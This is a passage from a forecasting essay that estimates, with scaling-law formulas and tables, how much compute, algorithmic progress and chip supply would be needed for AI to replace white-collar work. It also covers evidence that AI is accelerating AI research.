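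Still, the table is weaker evidence against Pachocki's argument than it first appears. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the extensive reasoning training that OpenAI gave to o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. This is only one pair, but it is what we would expect if pretraining sets a model's potential and later training determines how much of it a user gets.

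Anthropic's newest figures support the same conclusion. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its AECI score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but his evidence shows that loss can't be used to rank finished models that have had different amounts of later training.

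### Comparing one developer with another

A loss of 0.76 at OpenAI and 0.76 at another company needn't mean the same thing. If their tokenizers differ, they can convert their losses to bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts a fixed amount of text regardless of how a tokenizer divides it:

bits per byte = loss ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

Suppose one company reports a loss of 0.80 nats per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another reports 0.90 with tokens that average five. The first loss is 0.29 bits per byte and the second is 0.26, so the second model is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token.

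The companies also have to test on the same text. Microsoft could do this because OpenAI gave it access to the code and both use the same tokenizer. According to thezvi, Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called Microsoft's access to the code a special case and suggested that companies would in future need to use other test sets and measure loss in bits per byte.

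Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A company that trains on more code will get a lower loss on OpenAI's test, even if its model is no better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they trained small models on combinations of data and methods from different years between 2019 and 2025. They decided that loss on a fixed dataset wasn't a fair comparison, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. In their largest runs, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs. If that also holds for frontier models, much of the progress in pretraining comes from changes in data, which also make losses hard to compare.

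The same difficulty affects a single company's curve over time. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, their losses on its test would have fallen faster than their general ability rose. Kaplan also warns, according to IT之家, that developers could manipulate loss more easily once it became a target. They could, for example, add training text that resembles the test.

### Turning a loss into a distance

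If a forecaster knew the loss that marked full white-collar replacement, the compute would follow from the scaling law:

distance = log10 [ (current loss − floor) ÷ (target loss − floor) ] ÷ 0.154

The table shows the distance, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, from a loss of 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's next window and to two lower, hypothetical targets.

| Assumed floor | To a loss of 0.69 | To a loss of 0.65 | To a loss of 0.60 |
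|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 3.3 | Unreachable |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | Unreachable | Unreachable |

Even the shortest of these steps could take three times as much effective compute or 700 times as much, depending on where the floor is. OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. For code, the floor depends on things like the names programmers happen to choose for variables. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but he expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

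The published figures can't determine the floor either, because the compute estimates are too imprecise. Two models with known losses and compute would be enough to solve for it. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4o and lowered the loss from 0.904 to 0.876, which implies a floor of about 0.54 if the Chinchilla exponent applies and both models used equally efficient methods. If the true compute ratio were 1.3, the floor would be about 0.2, and if it were 10, the floor would be 0.81, which OpenAI's later models have already gone below.

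An even bigger gap in the method is that no one has established which loss corresponds to replacing white-collar work. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model behind the mathematics results was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of about 0.76, and in November it still fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. That would mean a loss of about 0.76 is not low enough when combined with the later training that OpenAI used in 2026. There is no comparable evidence for what would be low enough. It could be 0.70, 0.55, or a value below the floor.

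The loss at which AI would reach the milestone can also change. Naam equates five points on the public index with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a roughly 20-fold increase in task length. If developers find another improvement of that size in later stages of training, AI could reach the milestone at a higher loss than today's methods would require.

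To find the target by measurement, a developer would have to give the same later training to a series of base models and record how much office work each could do. Extrapolating the results would still require two fitted curves, one from compute to loss and another from loss to ability, and Krajewski and colleagues found that errors compound when curves are chained this way. The developer would also need a more suitable test than OpenAI's, because a model can become much better at predicting OpenAI's code without getting better at settling insurance claims.

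## How far do better algorithms, reinforcement learning and inference cut the compute needed?

Most of the distances calculated so far assume that AI methods become about three times as efficient every year. Researchers reduce the physical compute needed for a given level of ability by improving network design, the choice of training text and the training that follows pretraining. At a threefold yearly gain, a system that would have taken 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms takes about 1.4e28 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. But the threefold figure comes mainly from studies of pretraining, and other estimates range from about two to ten or more, depending on what counts as an improvement and how large the training run is.

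### Adding time to a scaling law

Retraining every old model with new methods would be far too expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain statistically. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on a few standard collections of text. They then fitted the Chinchilla scaling law with time added:

loss = floor + A / (N^α × e^(a × t)) + B / (D^β × e^(b × t))

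N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a reference year. The numbers a and b measure how quickly methods improve. As t grows, a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text reaches a lower loss, as if it had more parameters and had been trained on more text.

Effective model size doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and effective data every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to size times data, so the two growth rates add:

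1/T(compute) = 1/T(size) + 1/T(data)

where each T is a doubling time. If effective size doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues also estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their 90% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 months. Over six years, methods would improve about 500-fold at the central rate, but only about tenfold at the slow end. The fast end would mean a gain of nearly 70 billion-fold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues are sceptical of it.

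The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain when extended over 2014 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues warned that they hadn't directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also compared about 90 versions of the formula. In a few, better methods changed the exponents, which makes an improvement worth more in larger runs. These versions fitted almost as well as the preferred one, so the data were not enough to determine whether a single multiplier was the right description.

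### Newer estimates of the yearly rate

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated from experiments that algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.1-fold a year up to 2023. They also cite an argument by Whitfill that Ho and colleagues' method attributes some of the gains from compute to algorithms, because models with more compute also tended to look more efficient. Correcting for this might reduce the total gain about tenfold, which would lower the average annual gain over nine years from about 3-fold to 2.4-fold.

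Patel and Han's small-scale experiments give a similar figure. Multiplying the gains they measured from data and model design gives a 44-fold improvement between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9-fold a year.

These estimates leave out improvements that make a model more useful without lowering its pretraining loss. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that methods as a whole had improved about 4.5-fold a year over the previous two years, measured by performance on work such as independent software engineering. He based this on a rough comparison of how much models had gained from compute and from everything else, and said the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

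| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and design of small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining up to 2023, compared with older networks | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Redwood Research | All methods, about 2023 to 2025 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

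The last column extends each rate to six years, longer than Greenblatt meant his rate to cover. There are also rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies, which would compound to six orders of magnitude over six years.

### Improvements that work better in larger runs

All of these rates are based on the assumption that an improvement cuts compute by the same factor in every training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption on a small modern transformer. They replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

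The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, a kind of network common in language research before transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient.

They then trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million, each at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the networks improved, from 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold. By contrast, restoring four older components to the transformer raised the compute needed by about the same factor at every size.

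At 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, their reconstruction has three parts:

- Replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a 352-fold gain.
- Adopting Chinchilla's balance between model size and data gave another 3.7-fold.
- Improvements that don't depend on scale gave 2.6-fold.

Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold. At 1e16 FLOP, the same decade of research might have produced only a 20-fold gain. A small developer could therefore benefit much less than a large one from the same methods.

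The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from tiny models, and a small change in the LSTM's measured exponent would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM tuning might narrow the gap. But the direction of the result is plausible, and it would explain why Ho and colleagues inferred much larger gains than researchers can reproduce in small experiments.

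Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline, so a forecaster could report different rates for the same models. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with each model trained on more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

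### A method worth 1.1 times or 4 times

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. In his example, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 1e20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 1e25. If the gain follows a straight line on logarithmic scales between and beyond those points, then

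multiplier = 1.1 × (C / 1e20)^0.112

where C is physical training compute and the exponent is log10(4/1.1) ÷ 5. The method would be worth 1.8 times at 1e22 FLOP and 6.7 times at 1e27. At 1e18 it would be worth only about 0.7 times, so a researcher who tested it in very small runs might reject it.

Suppose a milestone would take 1e30 FLOP without this method. The new requirement depends on where the forecaster measures the multiplier:

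| Multiplier used | New requirement (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above 1e26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, from small runs | 9e29 | 4.0 |
| 4, from runs of 1e25 | 2.5e29 | 3.4 |
| Full curve | 9e28 | 3.0 |

In the last row, the requirement is the value of C at which C times the multiplier equals 1e30. The multiplier is about 11 at that scale. Because the multiplier grows with scale, the milestone is closer than a fixed multiplier implies, as long as developers keep building larger training runs and the multiplier keeps following the same curve. If training runs had stopped growing at 1e25 FLOP, the multiplier would never have exceeded 4.

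This condition matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster while the amount of hardware barely changes. Davidson was responding to several essays, including Epoch AI's "How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?", which suggested that scale dependence makes such an explosion less likely. In many models of the process, the outcome depends on

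r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but diminishing returns slow it if r is below 1. Estimates of r based on past efficiency gains may be too high, because some of those gains appeared only as training runs grew.

Davidson agrees that this bias is real but thinks it is small, because AI companies probably compare new methods with recent ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the newer model, the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

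The mixture-of-experts example supports Davidson. A threefold increase in compute raises the multiplier by only 13%, whereas a thousandfold increase more than doubles it. But going from a 3.3-fold gain to a 2.5-fold one lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would turn an r of 1.2 into 0.9. These numbers are hypothetical, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones. Until they do, it is reasonable to expect a modest bias, though if r is close to 1, even a modest bias could determine whether it is above or below 1.

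### Paying for ability after pretraining

Instead of using more compute for pretraining, developers can also get more ability from the same base model by giving it more reinforcement learning or letting it write out more reasoning before it answers. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated in 2025 that switching from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute. The reasoning models cost much more to run.

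A rough calculation shows when using more compute for training, to reduce the compute needed for inference, lowers the total. A model with 450 billion active parameters, trained on 1e26 FLOP, uses about 9e11 FLOP per token. Suppose it needs 100,000 tokens to do a task with long reasoning, while a model trained on 1e27 FLOP needs 10,000. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, the larger model uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token.

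The smaller model then saves 9e26 FLOP in training but uses about 6e16 more FLOP on every task, so the saving disappears after about 15 billion tasks. A service with 100 million users would reach that number after 150 tasks per user. Long reasoning therefore reduces the compute needed to reach a milestone for the first time, but it can increase the total compute needed to do the work of a whole economy.

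Reinforcement learning adds to the compute needed for training. On Anthropic's index, the AECI, scores rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, which added the first large amount of reinforcement learning and the reasoning it taught. They rose another 6.5 points from o1 to o3, for which OpenAI reported using ten times as much reinforcement learning, according to Redwood Research. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because methods improved at the same time and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1's training used.

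In May 2025, Greenblatt guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. He thought companies already had enough hardware to increase reinforcement learning compute about 30-fold, and he expected each of the next two or three tenfold increases to add a similar amount of ability.

Some of the speed of recent progress must be temporary, however, because reinforcement learning started from a very low share of training compute. If it used 1% as much compute as pretraining and grew 100-fold a year while pretraining grew fivefold, it would catch up in about 18 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the company's total budget.

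*METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier revision of METR's data, used this reasoning to predict that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It noted that they were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR's figures from November 2026 still show roughly tenfold growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and a rate of improvement about two to three times as high as before. Heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months, so Epoch AI couldn't say how much each contributed. Progress didn't speed up on one of its four measures, a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts at each task, which may prevent them from making much use of extra inference.

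Reinforcement learning may run short of training tasks before it runs short of chips. Each task needs a problem to attempt and a way to score the answer. Greenblatt thought the number of useful tasks was already the main constraint in 2025, and that progress would slow if people had to build most of them by hand. One reader of his post expected companies to concentrate on valuable fields with quick feedback, such as software, leaving models with much more uneven abilities. If so, an average exchange rate between reinforcement learning and pretraining would overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning for jobs whose results are hard to score.

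### Why Anthropic's models started improving faster

The best evidence about the current rate of progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and had access to internal data on training, compute and unreleased models.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

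METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but considers that number very uncertain. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would be about 1.2.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces podcasts on AI risk, explains part of the reasoning. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted. Staff also say they test many more ideas than before. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a whole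 company.

Outsiders can't check most of the argument. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that METR submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The cuts include the analysis of what might slow progress and the detailed description of the data METR saw. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

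The public index scores have other possible explanations. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

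*Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Mythos took about 1e27 FLOP to train. That roughly matches the long-run industry trend, but it could be a large step for Anthropic, in which case the company's later models might improve more slowly. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

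The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic is getting the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, which let it catch up and then lead. If AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading edge of the field should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before the first, but each company has sped up only once.

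METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total growing faster. METR saw compute figures for the separate kinds of training and still attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so both accounts may be partly right. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, progress should slow once its share of compute stops rising. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve, unless something else becomes scarce. METR saw no clear sign of such a limit for the next 12 months but isn't confident about that.

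Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its threshold.

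### Does effective compute still work as a unit?

To use METR's result in the distance formula, a forecaster has to convert a faster rise in scores into effective compute. The table shows how fast methods would now have to improve, assuming that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of index points. The calculation also assumes that effective compute grew 15-fold a year before October 2025, with a factor of five from hardware and three from methods, and that the hardware factor hasn't changed.

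| Pace of progress compared with before | Implied yearly gain from methods | Time to cover two orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3-fold | 20 months |
| 1.4 times (Ord) | 9-fold | 15 months |
| 1.9 times (METR's index result) | 34-fold | 11 months |
| 3 times (the upper figure METR mentions) | 680-fold | 7 months |

The implied gain from methods varies by a factor of more than 200, but the time varies by a factor of only three. Effective compute is therefore more useful for tracking total progress than for estimating how much of it came from hardware and how much from methods. A 34-fold yearly gain is well above even the rumoured tenfold gain, so the assumption about index points may be wrong.

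Distances measured in FLOP with a given year's algorithms become less precise as that year gets further away. The short-horizon anchor of 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is 1.1 to 2.1 orders of magnitude away if efficiency has tripled every year. The distance is 2.1 to 3.1 orders at Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1-fold a year, and 0.1 to 1.1 at Greenblatt's 4.5-fold. Choosing between those two rates moves the result by two orders of magnitude, but would move it by only 0.7 if the reference year were 2024.

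Redwood Research still treats effective compute as a useful baseline, but cautions that progress sometimes comes in jumps and that recent methods have helped far more with mathematics and competitive programming than with other work. Greenblatt also argues that purchased data and hand-built training tasks should not count towards the multiplier. If a developer buys an insurer's old claim files, the model may learn to settle claims without becoming more efficient at anything else, and the next developer has to buy similar files.

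Effective compute is still usable as a rough unit, probably to within about an order of magnitude, if the reference year is recent and the forecaster measures efficiency in large training runs and on work similar to the milestone. None of the older estimates of the compute needed for full white-collar replacement meets all three conditions. A new estimate could avoid having to account for past efficiency gains by stating the requirement in physical FLOP for 2026 algorithms. The forecaster would still have to guess how much future methods will lower that figure before anyone can afford the training run.

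## Is there enough compute to train such systems and run them as workers?

A developer needs enough chips for a few months to train a capable system, and employers then need enough chips to run a copy for every job all year round. The world could have enough chips to train such a system years before it has enough to run all the copies.

### How fast training compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) attributes the fivefold yearly growth in training compute to more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Chips are improving fairly slowly: performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and frontier models should reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth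 would fall to about 3.6-fold a year. Most of the remaining growth comes from buying or renting more chips, and the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year.

Existing data centres could already train much larger models than today's. Analysts count their capacity in H100 equivalents, after a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's theoretical speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 2e15 FLOP/s. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If it ran at 30% of its theoretical speed (an assumed figure) for nine months, the total would be

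1.5e6 chips × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 2.4e7 seconds ≈ 2e28 FLOP

That is 20 to 200 times what current training runs use. Meta's Hyperion site should have about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

Developers are unlikely to use a whole site this way, because they also need the chips to serve customers and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between running models and research in 2025. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

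### A 2024 forecast of the limits

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be technically possible by 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* covers four constraints:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, on a single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, spread across several regions | 2e28 to 2e30 |
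| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took 4e25 FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

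The forecast has held up fairly well so far. It assumed fourfold yearly growth, which would bring the largest training runs to about 1.1e27 FLOP by December 2026. Grok 4 was nearly a year ahead of that path in mid-2025 and GPT-6 Astra is probably close to it, though the training runs for most Claude models are at least ten times smaller. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and developers can build one of that size in about two years. Training runs would have to grow 3.8-fold a year from 1e27 FLOP, or 6.7-fold a year from 1e26, to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

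The time chips spend moving data may become a problem sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* warned that it would start to limit training beyond 2e28 FLOP, which is about what Colossus 2 could do in nine months. Developers might get around this by processing more text at once in each training step.

### Who pays for the chips

World spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and in June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that this spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.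 Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

The leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. They could then grow only about as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees weak signs that this rate is falling, though they may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

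To keep compute growing fourfold a year after that point, the industry would have to raise its spending about 2.7-fold every year, because a dollar buys only 1.49 times as much computing each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend $19 trillion in 2030, about what the imaginary planner in GATE would invest. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect a slowdown to stop progress, because even constant spending adds chips every year.

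### Converting a distance into years

With steady growth, the time needed to cover a distance is

years = distance ÷ [log10(yearly growth in compute) + log10(yearly gain in efficiency)]

If the distance is four orders of magnitude and physical compute grows at an illustrative 4.5-fold a year, or 0.65 orders of magnitude, compute alone would cover it in about six years (4 ÷ 0.65). If efficiency also tripled every year, the combined rate would be 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, and covering the distance would take about three and a half years (4 ÷ 1.13). The table uses current rates for compute instead. Its last column assumes that efficiency gains slow in proportion to compute, since developers need chips to test new methods.

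| Yearly growth in training compute | Compute alone | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency slows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (trend since 2020) | 5.7 years | 3.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 3.6-fold (runs stop getting longer) | 7.2 years | 3.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.5-fold (growth in chip sales) | 10 years | 4.6 years | 6.0 years |
| 1.49-fold (constant spending) | 23 years | 6.2 years | 14 years |

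On the current trend, developers would cover four orders of magnitude by spring 2030. About 2.4 of them would come from more physical compute and the rest from gains in efficiency. That means a training run of 2e28 to 2e29 FLOP, which is within Epoch AI's limits for that year. Without any gain in efficiency, the same distance would require 1e30 to 1e31 FLOP, well beyond what Epoch AI thought likely by 2030.

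### What a slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, a time horizon depends on effective training compute, and efficiency improves only as fast as developers add compute for experiments. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, then

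growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon when training compute rises by 1% with no change in methods. The eventual percentage increase in efficiency when compute for experiments rises by 1% is r. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the tasks a system can complete 2.8 times as long if methods don't change. This is close to the 2.6-fold figure from the LessWrong data after correcting for efficiency. If r is 0.95, as estimated for OpenAI, better methods from extra experiments raise the gain to about 7.7-fold.

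The model was tested on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same methods. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in task length within the families, and 95% after adjusting for how well each model balanced size and data. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, which imply that its compute will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI then completes month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% success, it reaches the same milestone seven years later than the trend suggests. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer, and even week-long tasks come seven years late instead of two.

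Whitfill and colleagues based these dates on horizons doubling every seven months, but the latest figure is 3.6 months. Nothing suggests that compute growth has sped up nearly as much, so horizons and compute evidently haven't kept to the fixed ratio in the model. If the recent trend continues, AI will reach month-long tasks at 50% success in 2027, before the slowdown begins. A slowdown would still matter for longer tasks and higher reliability, which full white-collar replacement probably requires.

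The model also assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion. In a later paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill, calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra chips or staff if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though the gain has been increasing. The assumption therefore looks reasonable for now, but it could fail within the forecast period.

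### Counting digital workers

Once a capable system exists, the number of workers it can replace depends on how much computing power is available to run it:

digital workers = tokens the chips can generate in a day ÷ tokens needed for a person's working day

Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI and GPT-5, using figures for about September 2025. It estimated that OpenAI used 480,000 H100 equivalents to run models, enough for about 1e25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 1e11 to 6e11 FLOP per token, so these chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. This range is consistent with ChatGPT's usage, which was probably about 4 billion messages a day and suggests around 20 trillion tokens a day once business customers are included. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

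It is harder to estimate how many tokens it takes to match a person's working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If GPT-5 needed the same number of tokens to do the same work, OpenAI could run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers.

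Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, counting only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. Dividing OpenAI's compute by Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute gives only about 100,000 workers, because a model like GPT-5 does much less arithmetic than a brain in the same working day. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimated that the world's AI chips of 2024 were equivalent to between 100,000 and 10 million brains.

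### How far short of a billion

There seems to be no official count of the world's white-collar workers. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, puts the number of knowledge workers at roughly 1 billion, without giving a source. That is about 140 times the 7 million digital workers, a shortfall of 2.2 orders of magnitude. The shortfall is 3.4 orders at one end of Epoch AI's interval and 0.5 at the other. If the 1 billion figure is off by a factor of two, each shortfall changes by only 0.3 orders.

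Milkweed compared the same billion workers with all the AI chips in the world. Milkweed estimated from METR's cost figures that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour. The 4 million H100 equivalents that existed at the end of 2024 could therefore do 8 million hours of work every hour, which Milkweed treats as 8 million workers, or about 1% of the billion. This is an undercount, because a chip can work 168 hours a week and a person usually works about 40. If we correct for that, the chips could do the work of about 34 million people.

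The stock of chips has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, after the stock tripled in a year. The *Compute Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario projected a similar path, from 10 million to 100 million over three years. If the stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it is now about 50 million.

If half of those chips ran digital workers that used as much compute per hour of work as GPT-5, they could do the work of about 365 million people. The shortfall would be only a factor of about 2.5 (0.4 orders of magnitude). OpenAI alone might be able to replace about 50 million people if its capacity quadrupled in 2026 and half of it went to running models. But GPT-5 can't do these people's jobs, and a system capable of doing them would probably need much more compute per hour of work.

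### What changes the number

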